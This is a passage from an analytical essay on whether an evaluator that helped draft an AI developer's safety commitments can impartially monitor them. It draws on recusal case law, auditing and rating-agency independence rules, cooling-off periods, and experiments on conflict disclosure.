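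IESBA's test for accountants uses a similar observer, but that person must probably conclude that something has compromised the assessor. The British test requires only a real possibility of bias, so it should cover more cases. The American constitutional test is harder to meet because the likelihood of bias must be "too high to be constitutionally tolerable", although statutes and codes of conduct often require judges to withdraw when the likelihood is lower.

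### American judges who had investigated or prosecuted

The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Murchison* (1955) concerned a Michigan judge who served as a "one-man grand jury", questioning witnesses in secret about gambling and police bribery. He concluded that Murchison, a Detroit policeman, had lied to him. Another witness, White, refused to answer without a lawyer. The judge charged both men with contempt, then tried and convicted them himself in open court.

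The Supreme Court reversed the convictions, reasoning that someone who has helped accuse a person cannot be wholly disinterested in whether that person is guilty. It was also troubled that the judge, in finding White guilty, had relied on White's "insolent" manner at the secret hearing, which he admitted the record did not show. White's lawyer could not cross-examine the judge about that impression.

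A monitor who relies on an unrecorded remark by a developer's lawyer during the negotiations puts the developer in a similar position. The three dissenting justices in *Murchison* pointed out that nobody had shown that the judge was biased, and that judges had long punished contempts they saw in their own courtrooms.

Twenty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) limited that principle. Wisconsin's medical board was investigating Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee. It suspected him of practising under another name, letting an unlicensed doctor work at his clinic and splitting fees. After holding investigative hearings, the board planned another to decide whether to suspend his licence. A lower court blocked that hearing, ruling that the board could not fairly judge charges that came from its own investigation.

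The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It presumed that officials are honest, and required anyone challenging the arrangement to show that the risk of bias was too great, given how people actually think. The board had so far decided only that there was probable cause, which is a different question from whether Larkin had broken the rules. Larkin's lawyer had also attended the investigative hearings and knew the evidence, whereas White's lawyer could not test what the judge remembered.

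The Court doubted that board members would be so "psychologically wedded" to their complaints that they would avoid admitting a mistake. It wrote this seven years before Bazerman and colleagues' experiment on promotions, and might be less confident today. But choosing a store manager is a firmer commitment than finding probable cause, so the experiment does not show the Court was wrong about the board.

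Two footnotes in *Withrow* are directly relevant to participating monitors. In one, the Court quotes a treatise which says that the federal statute on agency procedure does not forbid officials to combine judging with negotiating settlements, and probably should not forbid it. The statute does separate investigating staff from decision-makers, but it exempts agency heads. In the other footnote, the Court warns that letting someone review their own earlier decisions raises problems that Larkin's case did not.

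The monitor in the invented example could fall under either footnote. Checking whether a model scored below 20% resembles applying a settlement that the monitor helped negotiate. If someone objects that the test does not measure the danger, the monitor has to review its own choice of test.

#### The prosecutor who became chief justice

*Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) arose from a 1984 murder. Ronald Castille, then Philadelphia's district attorney, approved a prosecutor's request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams, who was sentenced to death. In 2012 a state court found that the prosecutor had suppressed evidence that could have helped Williams, and it ordered a new sentencing hearing. The state appealed to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, where Castille was by then chief justice.

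Williams asked Castille to withdraw, or at least to let the full court decide whether he should. Castille refused both requests without explanation, according to the official summary in the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016). He then joined the ruling that reinstated Williams's death sentence, and retired two weeks later.

The US Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for Williams (ABA Journal, *DA-turned-justice violated due process by refusing to recuse in inmate's appeal*). It held that the risk of bias is too high when a judge earlier had "significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision" in the defendant's case. In the majority opinion, quoted by the Constitutional Law Reporter (2016), Kennedy expressed concern that such a judge might have an "improper, if inadvertent, motive to validate and preserve" the earlier result. This motive is very close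 to what accountants call a self-review threat.

Castille had described his part in such decisions as minor. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, Lev (2019) quotes a 2006 opinion from another capital case in which Castille called his approvals formal and said they meant only that he agreed with his assistants that the death penalty statute applied. Lev also quotes a 1993 newspaper report of Castille campaigning for the court on his 45 death-penalty convictions. Lev's slides take Williams's side, but the contrast is fair because it is hard to claim credit for a decision in an election and later call it a formality.

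According to Justia's summary of *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the Court considered Castille obliged to withdraw even though nearly three decades had passed since the approval and many other people had worked on the prosecution.

The Court also ordered a fresh hearing without asking whether Castille's vote had decided the case. Judges' discussions are confidential, so nobody could tell whether he had influenced his colleagues, and an easy majority might mean that he had persuaded them. On this reasoning, adding two outsiders to a panel would not remove the risk posed by a monitor who had helped negotiate the commitments. The employees in Barcelona who shared their manager's favouritism towards a new hire are slight evidence that one person's bias can spread to colleagues.

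The dissenters found no violation, though they did not defend Castille's conduct. As Stanford Law School's *Williams v. Pennsylvania and How Roles Shape Criminal Justice* (2016) explains, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito would have found a violation only if Castille had ruled on the same issue he had handled as a prosecutor. As a prosecutor, he had decided whether to seek the death penalty, and the appeal did not review that decision. Justice Clarence Thomas thought the appeal and the original prosecution were not even the same case.

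A monitor who helped set the 20% threshold could use Roberts's argument, since choosing a threshold and comparing a score with it are different tasks. But even though the legal issue had changed, Castille's later ruling could still protect or undo the result he had sought. A breach finding can likewise damage the agreement the monitor helped make.

SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* calls the *Williams* rule new but narrow. Its fit with *Withrow* is not obvious. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* argues that *Williams* raises a substantial question about agencies that both accuse and judge. One way to reconcile the cases is that Wisconsin's board was still investigating, whereas Castille had already taken a side. On this reading, a monitor is closer to the board if it advised both parties on a test, and closer to Castille if it fought for a strict threshold.

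### Rehnquist and the judge who has already spoken

In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled by one vote against opponents of the US Army's surveillance of civilians, with Justice William Rehnquist in the majority. A year earlier, as a Justice Department official, he had told a Senate subcommittee that he thought the law was against the challengers, and had mentioned their case by name. The challengers asked him to disqualify himself, and he refused in a published memorandum.

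Rehnquist wrote that he had played no part in the government's conduct of the case, and that public statements about the law should not disqualify a judge. He cited justices who had heard cases about statutes they had helped write. Hugo Black was a principal author of the Fair Labor Standards Act as a senator, and later heard the case that upheld it. Felix Frankfurter played an important part in drafting a 1932 act that restricted court orders against strikers, and later heard one of the leading cases on its scope.

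Rehnquist argued that someone who joined the Court with no opinions about the Constitution would show "lack of qualification, not lack of bias". This is persuasive for general views, since an evaluator that has never published an opinion on what makes safeguards adequate is probably not a good one. The argument is weaker when a judge has made a statement about the very case they later decide. Frankfurter's participation shows only what the Court tolerated, because nobody knows how a justice who had not drafted the act would have read it.

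The Los Angeles Times (1986) reports that the American Bar Association soon approved a stricter standard, under which a judge who used to work for a government agency should withdraw if someone might question their impartiality. In 1974 Congress changed the law to require federal judges to withdraw whenever their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". It also disqualified judges from a case if they had expressed an opinion on its merits as government employees.

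### People who made a rule and later judged it

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this guarantee several times to people who helped make a rule and then decided a dispute about it. These cases are closer to monitoring than the American ones, because a monitor that helped write a commitment is also judging conduct under its own rule.

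In *Procola v. Luxembourg* (1995), a dairy cooperative challenged a regulation that applied milk quotas to earlier years. Luxembourg's Council of State both advised the government on draft regulations and heard challenges to them. Four of the five members who heard Procola's challenge had helped advise the government on that regulation. The European court found a violation because Procola could reasonably fear that the four would feel bound by their earlier advice.

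The Dutch Council of State also both advised on legislation and judged cases, but the European court reached the opposite result in *Kleyn and Others v. the Netherlands* (2003). The Council had advised on a bill setting out how the government should plan large transport projects. It later heard challenges from residents and businesses to the route of a freight railway from Rotterdam to the German border. The court found no violation, by twelve votes to five, because the advice on a general planning bill and the ruling on one railway's route did not concern the same decision.

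A monitor that wrote a general template for safety policies is therefore in a better position than one that helped a particular developer choose the 20% figure. This distinction is weaker if the dispute is about the template's own wording. If the template contained the word "adequate", for example, its author would be judging the same term in both roles.

In *McGonnell v. the United Kingdom* (2000), Richard McGonnell wanted permission to live in a converted packing shed in Guernsey, on land where the island's development plan did not allow housing. The Bailiff, Guernsey's senior judge, presided over the court that rejected his appeal. Five years earlier, the Bailiff had presided over the island's parliament when it adopted the plan. The European Court of Human Rights found that this earlier role was enough to cast doubt on his impartiality, although nobody had shown that he cared about the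 outcome of the vote.

The House of Lords' *R (Al-Hassan) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* attributes the outcome of the Guernsey case to the fact that the Bailiff's court was being asked to permit a departure from the plan, not simply to interpret and apply it. A person who helped to pass a plan may not want to allow exceptions to it, so the feared bias was towards severity. A developer asking to release a model that scores 21% would have the same reason to worry about a monitor that chose the 20% threshold.

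*Davidson v Scottish Ministers (No 2)* (2004) concerned a judge who had been more actively involved. Scott Davidson, a prisoner, asked a court to order Scotland's ministers to move him to better conditions, and the judges ruled that a 1947 act prevented them from making such an order. One of them, Lord Hardie, had been Lord Advocate, the Scottish government's chief law officer. While promoting the bill that created Scotland's parliament, he had told the House of Lords that the 1947 act would protect the new ministers from such orders.

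CaseMine's *Appellate Jurisdiction and Judicial Impartiality in Davidson v. Scottish Ministers* identifies these statements as the basis of the challenge. A second panel of Scottish judges set the ruling aside, and the House of Lords upheld their decision in *Davidson v Scottish Ministers* (2004). An observer could reasonably think Lord Hardie would find it hard to rule that his own public assurance had been wrong. Frankfurter had also judged a statute he helped draft, but Lord Hardie had given Parliament an answer to the same question that came before him as a judge.

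Being present when a decision is made, even silently, can be enough to disqualify someone from judging it later. In the prison case that discusses *McGonnell*, a deputy governor was present when the governor approved an order for intimate searches. When prisoners were charged with disobeying the order, the deputy governor decided whether it had been lawful. The Lords found apparent bias because his presence made him seem to have endorsed the order. Under this approach, a monitor that attended the drafting sessions could not defend its independence by showing that it never spoke.

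### The adjudicator who joined the settlement talks

*Glencot v Barrett* (2001) is the closest of these cases to the situation of a participating monitor, because the decision-maker helped two parties negotiate and then ruled between them. Ben Barrett, a brickwork contractor, had hired Glencot to supply steel posts for walls at a London exhibition centre. Glencot claimed about £350,000 extra, according to isurv's *Glencot Development & Design Ltd v Ben Barrett & Son (Contractors) Ltd*. It took the claim to adjudication, a fast procedure in which a private expert rules on a construction dispute.

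Glencot and Barrett settled several points at their first meeting with the adjudicator. Both then asked him to mediate the rest, as Tony Bingham recounts. The talks failed, so he resumed the adjudication and decided in Glencot's favour. Barrett refused to pay, arguing that he was no longer impartial and should have withdrawn.

Judge Humphrey LLoyd found that Barrett had a real prospect of showing apparent bias. CMS's *Adjudication and the requirement for natural justice* explains that the adjudicator had met each side separately during the mediation and had no duty to report what he heard. The other side could not answer statements it did not know about. Building's *Playing for both sides* (2001) notes that the adjudicator's own state of mind was irrelevant. In an experiment by Wistrich and colleagues, a demand heard during settlement talks changed judges' awards, which gives some support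 to LLoyd's concern.

The judge was deciding only whether Glencot could enforce the adjudicator's decision without a full trial, so he did not finally decide whether there had been apparent bias. He separately considered the part of the dispute that the mediation might have affected, and made a conditional order in Glencot's favour on the rest. Under a similar approach to the invented commitment, a finding about the test score could stand even if the finding on "adequate" could not.

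The analogy is imperfect because a monitor judges an agreement that was reached, and may want it to look like a good one. The adjudicator had no settlement to defend, because the talks failed. On the other hand, the monitor assesses conduct that happened after the talks, whereas the adjudicator had discussed the disputed payments in private before ruling on them.

### Consent and necessity

People can usually give up their right to object to apparent bias if they know the relevant facts. This allows the same person to mediate a dispute and then arbitrate it. The parties agree to negotiate with that person's help first, and to accept his or her binding decision if they can't settle.

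Under Hong Kong's Arbitration Ordinance, an arbitrator may mediate if all parties consent in writing. If the mediation fails, the arbitrator must disclose to all parties any confidential information from one of them that seems material to the dispute. The parties cannot then object to the arbitrator merely for having mediated. This deals with the problem in *Glencot*, but parties will be less frank in mediation if they know their admissions may reach the other side.

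Parties can also consent once a case has begun. In a 2002 case about children in care, Lord Mackay was one of the judges reviewing a system of "starring" the essential stages of a care plan. He had been the minister responsible for the underlying legislation in the House of Lords, and had suggested starring in a lecture. He told the lawyers this at the start, and they did not object. He then took part in the decision that struck the system down, which shows that someone who has promoted an idea can still rule against it.

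Consent is harder to obtain when the promise was made to the public. The developer and the monitor can both agree to the arrangement, but the people the safeguards are supposed to protect have not. Their doubts about the finding would be just as reasonable after the other two had agreed.

Courts also accept a biased judge when nobody else can decide, under the *rule of necessity*. Its supporters trace it to an English case of 1430, in which the chancellor of Oxford could judge a dispute to which he was a party because the law provided no substitute. In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges sued over cancelled pay rises. Because every federal judge had a financial interest in the result, the Supreme Court did not disqualify itself, and it ruled partly in the judges' favour.

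Rehnquist made a related argument in *Laird*. He thought he had a stronger duty to sit than an ordinary judge because no one can replace a Supreme Court justice who withdraws, and a tied vote leaves the lower court's decision in place without settling the law.

Necessity is a weak excuse for most monitors. In the earlier example, the developer had consulted four of the six organisations that could run the test. If either of the other two could do the work, necessity would not apply. If neither could, the developer would still have caused the shortage by consulting so widely, when it could have reserved one organisation as a future assessor.

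### The legal factors and the 19% score

These rules bind courts and public agencies but seldom private monitors. The US Constitution's due process clauses restrain government, so a citizen who thinks an evaluation firm favoured a developer cannot use *Williams* to overturn its report. *Glencot* is an exception, because the adjudicator was a private expert but a statute required him to be impartial. i-law's *Glencot Development and Design Ltd v Ben Barrett & Son (Contractors) Ltd* records that the court gave "impartial" its ordinary legal meaning. A contract could impose the same duty on a monitor. Otherwise, the cases are useful mainly as a guide to which kinds of earlier involvement should cause concern.

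| Factor | Stronger case for disqualification | Weaker case |
|---|---|---|
| Same matter | Advising on a regulation and then judging it (*Procola*) | Advising on a general bill and then judging one project (*Kleyn*) |
| Personal role | Approving the critical decision oneself (*Williams*) | Working for the same department with no part in the case (*Laird*) |
| Public advocacy | Publicly answering the exact question one later decides (*Davidson*) | Publishing general views on the law (*Laird*) |
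| Private information | Relying on a secret hearing (*Murchison*) or separate meetings (*Glencot*) | Using evidence that the other side has also heard (*Withrow*) |
| Discretion left by the text | Deciding whether to allow an exception (*McGonnell*) | Applying a clear rule as written |
| Consent | A party objects, or did not know the facts | The parties know the facts and do not object |
| Another judge | Someone else could decide | Nobody else has the authority (*Will*) |

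Courts have not said how much weight each factor carries, and they do not simply count the factors. In the invented example, the monitor judges the same commitment it helped to write, and another evaluator is available, so the answer depends mostly on the personal role, the private information and the wording.

If the model scored 8%, a court using the British test would probably let the monitor report that the developer had met term (a), because the wording would leave the monitor almost nothing to decide. If the model scored 19%, the monitor would also have to choose how to read "scores below 20%". A monitor that argued publicly for one reading during the negotiations would be in much the same position as Lord Hardie. If it only suggested the 20% figure, the court's decision is harder to predict.

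The case for disqualification is strongest when the monitor must judge whether safeguards are "adequate". Suppose the developer told the monitor in a private meeting that retraining defeats its safeguards. The monitor may then base its judgment partly on an admission that nobody else can examine. Or the monitor may have told the developer that the risk was acceptable, so finding a breach would contradict its own advice. In either case, a court would probably want someone else to decide.

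Courts mostly examine individuals' earlier involvement. The complaint in *Procola* was about four members of the Council, and in *Williams* it was about Castille. A court might therefore be more willing than IESBA to accept a negotiator's colleague who never attended the talks, because IESBA's definition of self-review covers earlier judgements by anyone in the same firm.

### Impartiality as one value among several

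Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) that the maxim that no one should judge their own case is a poor guide to designing institutions. Impartiality is valuable, but so are expertise, independence from other institutions, low costs and a willingness to act. A rule that removes every interested decision-maker may sacrifice too much of the others. American institutions already accept this tradeoff. Members of Congress set their own pay and judge disputes over their own elections, *Withrow* lets agencies judge the cases they investigate, and Rehnquist decided for himself whether he was too biased to sit.

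In one case of the signal-detection model, a reluctant but well-informed participant does the public less harm than an unbiased outsider, so a strict ban would make the public worse off.

A defender of the maxim can reply that this advantage disappears if the participant is reluctant enough, and that no one could tell how reluctant a monitor was from its reports. The people weighing impartiality against expertise also often want to keep both roles. A fixed rule prevents them from deciding in their own favour, even if it sometimes excludes a good judge.

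The trade may also be avoidable, since in the same model an outsider given the participant's knowledge did better than either the participant or an outsider without it. Vermeule's argument is most convincing where no such outsider exists, as when Congress judges its own elections or the Supreme Court rules on judges' pay. The parties to an AI commitment can usually name a separate assessor before negotiations start, so they have less reason to accept the bias. If only one organisation understands the test, they may have to accept some bias.

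## Recusal, cooling-off periods and disclosure

Private monitors seldom answer to a court, so the parties to a commitment usually have to decide what to do about a monitor who helped write it. They can take that person off the assessment, make them wait before assessing anything, or tell readers about the earlier role. Accountants, certifiers and financial regulators have rules on all three options. The rules differ a good deal in how long they treat earlier involvement as a problem and how much they rely on disclosure to solve it.

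### How a recusal works

Suppose an evaluation firm advised on the invented commitment, and the analyst who proposed the 20% threshold is now on the team that will assess the developer. If the analyst withdraws from the decision because of that earlier role, the withdrawal is a recusal.

The firm first needs to define what triggers recusal. "Anyone who advised on, drafted or attended talks about a term under assessment" is usable because colleagues can check it against a calendar. "Anyone who feels unable to be impartial" is much less reliable, since the agents Moore and colleagues studied noticed only a small part of their own bias.

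The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which cover auditors who check their own employer's operations, require auditors to report a conflict of interest to the head of internal audit or a designated supervisor. An analyst who sees no conflict will report nothing, so colleagues, the developer and outsiders should be able to object too. The developer might object just to get rid of a strict assessor. Setting a deadline before the test helps, because an objection made then is more believable than one made after a poor score.

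Under the same standards, the head of internal audit decides whether the problem is affecting the auditor's work, and chooses a response after talking to some combination of the board, senior management and the managers under review. If the head has the conflict, it goes to the board. An outside monitor should not copy the consultation step too closely, because the managers under review would be the developer's, and they should not help choose their own assessor. A small evaluation firm may have nobody senior who stayed out of the negotiations, and would then need an outsider to decide.

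After withdrawing, the analyst can still write down what the negotiators meant by "adequate" and answer the new assessor's questions, provided that the developer can see and dispute both. The developer can then test the analyst's memory as evidence, which the lawyer in *Murchison* had no chance to do with the judge's. Showing the analyst a draft report is riskier. They may catch a mistake about how the test works, but if they see the breach finding, they can also lobby against it. The firm could send them only the passages that describe the test and keep their comments on file.

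If the analyst is recused, someone else has to do the assessment. The Institute of Internal Auditors suggests reassigning staff, rescheduling the work, changing its scope or outsourcing it. But a new assessor who reports to the analyst would hardly be independent, and rescheduling doesn't help if the developer can release the model in the meantime. Removing the word "adequate" from the scope would limit the report to the test score, and readers could easily mistake it for a full review.

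Internal auditors disclose their conflicts to managers and the board, which makes sense inside a company. If the developer made its promise to the public, the monitor should publish who withdrew, which terms they stopped assessing, who made that decision, who replaced them, and what contact they have had with their replacement since. If a conflict comes to light only after the report is out, the Institute of Internal Auditors requires the head of audit to discuss it with managers, the board or others affected. For a public report, this ought to include a public correction.

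### Where recusal fails

Rehnquist and Castille each ruled on their own recusal, and both stayed on their cases. It makes sense to require people with a conflict to report it, since they are often the first to know the facts, but much less sense to let them decide whether it matters.

Recusal also fails when the recused person keeps talking to the people who make the decision. SEC Actions' *Conflicts Draws Sanctions for Rating Agency* discusses a case that the American securities regulator brought against S&P Global Ratings in November 2022. In August 2017, an issuer whose deals S&P had not rated since 2015 asked it to rate some mortgage-backed securities. S&P first told the issuer that the deal had enough protection for an AAA rating, then found an error in its calculation. According to the regulator, commercial staff, who were supposed to have no part in ratings, pressed the analysts to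 stand by the first answer. A recused analyst who still works in the same office could put similar pressure on colleagues.

The hardest case is when the whole organisation took part in negotiating the commitments. Certification bodies, which check whether a company's management system meets a standard, often use freelance auditors who also run consultancies. A question submitted to European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, describes one auditor carrying out a client's annual check while another auditor for the same certification body was advising that client.

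One national accreditation body had allowed certifiers to certify their freelancers' consultancy clients if they used different auditors and informed their impartiality committees. European Accreditation took a stricter view in its answer to *Question 33.1 Impartiality* (2017). It treated a freelancer with their own consultancy company as a related organisation, so the certifier should wait two years before certifying the freelancer's client, or take a similar measure.

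If the evaluation firm endorsed the 20% threshold, the firm itself would have to withdraw. Replacing the analyst with a colleague would remove the analyst's pride as a source of bias, but the firm's reputation would still be at stake. The colleague may also hope to be promoted by whoever approved the advice.

### Periods and bars in current rules

Five sets of rules show how differently regulators and professions treat the same concern about independence. The first is the internal auditors' standards. The second is the international standard for certifiers, summarised in the accreditation body IAS's slides, *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 5* (2016). The third is the accountants' code, which IESBA's *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021) tightened on advice to audit clients. The fourth is the auditor provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, now in the U.S.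 Code's *§ 78j–1*. The fifth is a rule for rating agencies that the SEC, the American securities regulator, adopted in 2009.

| Rules | Earlier or other role | Who has to stay out | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Responsibility for the activity | The individual | 12 months, as a presumption |
| Internal auditors | Advice on the activity | The head of audit decides | No fixed period |
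| Certifiers | Internal audits for the client, or consultancy by a related body | The certification body | Two years |
| Certifiers | Consultancy by one of its auditors | The individual | Two years |
| Accountants' code, public interest audit clients | Any service that might create a self-review threat | The firm and its network | While it is the auditor; no fixed period for earlier services |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Eight listed kinds of service, plus any the audit regulator adds | The firm | While it does the audit |
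| Sarbanes-Oxley | Leading or reviewing the audit five years running | That partner | At least one year |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Working on the audit before becoming a top officer of the client | The officer's old firm | One year |
| US rating agencies | Recommendations on the issuer's structure, assets, debts or activities | The agency, even if an affiliate gave the advice | No end date |

The 12-month rule for internal auditors covers only people who were responsible for an activity, and it presumes that their objectivity is impaired during that period. The problem does not necessarily end after 12 months, because the Institute of Internal Auditors also tells auditors, with no time limit, to refrain from assessing specific activities they used to be responsible for. If an auditor previously gave advice, the head of audit must confirm that it does not impair objectivity and choose staff accordingly.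 Our analyst only advised, so the 12-month presumption would not apply to them.

The certifiers' two-year wait is also less strict than a ban. The standard calls it a "recognized mitigation", and the association's phrase "or a similar mitigation" suggests that a certifier could take a different measure instead. The certification body itself is not allowed to sell management-system consultancy at all, so the wait mostly concerns related organizations and freelancers. Accredia (2016), Italy's accreditation body, defines consultancy as taking part in defining, implementing or maintaining the client's system, for example by drawing up procedures or giving specific advice. A monitor who wrote the developer's internal safety procedures clearly meets that definition, while one who suggested a threshold for a public promise is a borderline case.

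Sarbanes-Oxley bans auditors from providing a client with services such as bookkeeping and financial-system design "contemporaneously with the audit", but sets no waiting period after those services end. Clients may still buy other services from their auditor, including tax advice, if their audit committee approves beforehand. The Act's one-year bar applies when someone who worked on the audit takes a job such as the client's finance chief, because former colleagues would otherwise be checking a friend's work.

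#### Feedback and recommendations

IESBA is stricter about advice than Congress was. Its code bars auditors from providing any service that might create a self-review threat if the client is a public interest entity. These entities include banks and companies with publicly traded shares. IESBA considers that no safeguard can reduce this threat to an acceptable level. ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2025) reproduces the 2024 edition of IESBA's code, which broadened the definition of a public interest entity for accounting periods starting from mid-December 2024.

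Advice that comes out of the audit itself is exempt, so an auditor who finds a weak control can recommend a better one, as long as management makes the decision. A ban without this exception would be hard to follow, because an assessor who finds a fault can hardly avoid hinting at the remedy. Such a ban would also cover a monitor whose comments on a draft report lead the developer to change it, as happened with METR and Anthropic.

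The SEC lets a rating agency tell an issuer that its pool of mortgages is too concentrated in one region for the rating it wants. But if an analyst recommends how to change the pool, the agency may not rate it. The issuer has to work out the change itself and submit the new pool as if it were a new deal. Some people wanted the SEC to go further and require issuers to settle the structure before the rating process began. The SEC refused because investors want securities with particular ratings, and an issuer that could not adjust its pool might end up with securities nobody would buy.

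Issuers can learn a great deal from permitted feedback. Suppose an issuer knows that the largest AAA tranche the agency will accept is between $65 million and $75 million. Even if the agency answers only yes or no to each proposal, five proposals narrow the range to about $300,000, and the issuer gets nearly the same structure that an adviser would have recommended. But because the agency has not chosen the structure, its analysts have less of their own judgement to defend. Separating feedback from advice therefore somewhat reduces self-review, although it does little to stop issuers from designing securities to just meet the agency's criteria.

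A monitor under such a rule could tell the developer that retraining defeats its safeguards, but if the monitor recommended a specific replacement, the rule would bar it from assessing whether that replacement was adequate.

Most compliance reviews would count as assurance work other than audits and reviews of accounts, and IESBA has no such blanket ban for that work. A firm can give the advisory work to people outside the assessment team or have an uninvolved reviewer check the results. If these steps do not reduce the threat enough, the firm has to change or give up the advisory work, or end the assessment.

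### What waiting can cure

A waiting period works best against conflicts that come from relationships. After two years, some of the engineers the analyst worked with will have left the developer, and the firm may no longer be hoping for more work from it, but the analyst will still have proposed the 20% figure. In *Williams*, nearly three decades did not cure the conflict created by a judge's earlier decision as a prosecutor in the same case.

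The signal-detection model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose that 0.6 of *k*, the monitor's personal cost of finding a breach, comes from relationships that weaken by half each year, and 0.4 comes from authorship, which does not weaken. After *t* years,

$$k(t) = 0.6 \times 2^{-t} + 0.4$$

so *k* falls from 1 to 0.55 in two years and never goes below 0.4. If the monitor is still as well informed as before (*d* = 1.5), it now misses 45% of breaches instead of 57%, and the expected loss to the public drops from 0.38 to 0.34.

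But the monitor's knowledge of the developer also becomes outdated. If *d* falls to 1.2 over the same two years, the monitor misses 57% of breaches again and the loss is 0.41, almost the same as the uninformed outsider's 0.42. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, and I would not be surprised if the effect of authorship did fade somewhat in practice, for instance after the parties had rewritten the clause. Still, a wait long enough to end a friendship may also outdate the knowledge that made the monitor worth choosing.

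The cooling-off period also has to fit the review schedule. If the monitor reviews the developer 9, 21 and 33 months after the talks, a 12-month bar excludes the analyst from only the first review, and a 24-month bar from the first two.

For services that a firm provided before it became the auditor, IESBA relies on review by another firm instead of a fixed cooling-off period. A firm that once advised a public interest entity can become its auditor if the advisory work has stopped and a reasonable outsider would accept that the firm has dealt with the threat to its independence. The firm could show that the previous auditor has already examined the results of the advice, or have another firm either evaluate the advisory work or redo it and take responsibility for the result.

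Review by a second evaluator addresses the conflict of having helped write the commitments better than a cooling-off period does. If another evaluator had checked whether the test measures the danger, the analyst's firm would no longer be the only judge of its own choice. The remedy is incomplete, because the firm would still prefer the second evaluator to have agreed with it.

### Telling readers about the earlier role

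Disclosure takes little effort and keeps the well-informed monitor in place. It works if readers know how much to discount the findings and if the monitor behaves no worse after disclosing the conflict. An experiment with jars of coins casts doubt on both conditions.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate how much money was in several jars. The estimators saw the jars briefly from a distance, while advisers examined them closely and suggested a figure for each. Estimators were paid more for accurate guesses. Some advisers were also paid more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers were paid more for high guesses learned about this arrangement.

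Advisers who gained when the estimator guessed accurately suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained when the estimator guessed high suggested about $20 if the estimator did not know about this incentive, and about $24 if the estimator did. Estimators who knew discounted the advice by about $6, compared with about $3 for those who did not. The extra $3 discount did not fully offset the $4 increase in the advice, so their estimates ended up about $1 higher.

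Advisers who disclosed a conflict may have exaggerated more because they expected their advice to be discounted, or because they felt the warning made exaggeration fair. Either motive would be a problem in a monitor's report. A monitor that opens its report by frankly describing its role in the negotiations may then feel freer to slant its findings, and readers may think they have fully allowed for the bias when they have allowed for only part of it.

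*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, again found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. This is a reason for the body that appoints the monitor, rather than the monitor, to publish the conflict.

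Other experiments are more encouraging about disclosure. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could punish the adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. An evaluator that knows it must publish its part in drafting the commitments may turn down either the drafting or the monitoring.

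The advisers in the coin experiment wanted money and dealt with a stranger they would not advise again. A monitor publishes under its own name and may review the same developer next year, so it has more to lose from exaggeration. However, the estimators in the experiment had an easier task than a monitor's readers do. Those who were warned knew that the advice was probably too high, whereas the bias of a monitor that helped negotiate the commitments can go either way. A disclosure such as "We argued for 10% and accepted 20%" is therefore more useful than "We helped to choose the threshold", which gives readers no direction in which to correct.

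Regulators differ on disclosure. Several rating agencies asked the SEC to let them disclose and manage the conflict created by their recommendations, but the SEC refused because it thought nobody could stay objective about their own work. IESBA is more permissive outside audits. When a firm's compliance report on a public interest entity goes to a regulator, IESBA encourages the firm to tell the regulator about any self-review threat and the steps taken to address it.

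### Twelve assessors

Strict recusal rules can leave too few qualified assessors. If a field has 12, of whom 7 helped to draft the commitment and 3 others hold shares in the developer, excluding both groups leaves 2, too few for a panel of three. If each of those 2 has an independent one in four chance of being busy or working for a competitor, there is a 44% chance that at least one cannot serve and a 6% chance that neither can. A bar on whole organisations could also exclude one of them for working at the same firm as a drafter.

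The shareholders are the easiest to bring back. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.17g–5* (2021) lets a rating agency's staff own securities in the companies it rates, if the agency discloses and manages the conflict. However, the agency may not issue a rating if the agency, an analyst who worked on the rating, or the person who approved it directly owns such securities. Under that approach, the 3 assessors who own shares could serve after selling them, bringing the total to 5. Selling may be difficult if the developer is a private company. The drafters have no equivalent remedy because they cannot undo their role in writing the commitments.

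Partial recusal excludes drafters only from assessing the terms they worked on, so some of them can stay on as monitors. If 4 of the 7 drafters worked only on the test, 2 only on the safeguards clause, and 1 on both, the 4 could assess the safeguards clause, the 2 could assess the test, and the remaining drafter could assess neither.

| Rule | Can judge the test score | Can judge "adequate" |
|---|---|---|
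| Full bar | 2 | 2 |
| Full bar, shares sold | 5 | 5 |
| Recusal by term | 4 | 6 |
| Recusal by term, shares sold | 7 | 9 |

Recusing assessors only from the terms they negotiated leaves more of them available, but it assumes that the terms were negotiated separately. If the developer accepted the 20% threshold in return for a looser safeguards clause, someone who bargained over the threshold has a stake in both terms. The British prison case, in which a deputy governor's silent presence was enough for a finding of apparent bias, also counts against an assessor who sat through the whole negotiation but spoke on only one clause. Recusal by term is easier to defend for specialists who each sent written advice on one term and never saw the rest.

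With the shares sold, the panel may not need to include any drafters. Its 3 members can come from the 5 people who drafted nothing, and the 7 drafters can give evidence on the record. In the signal-detection model, an outsider needed only part of the participant's extra knowledge to do as well as the participant, and the drafters could plausibly supply that part by answering questions.

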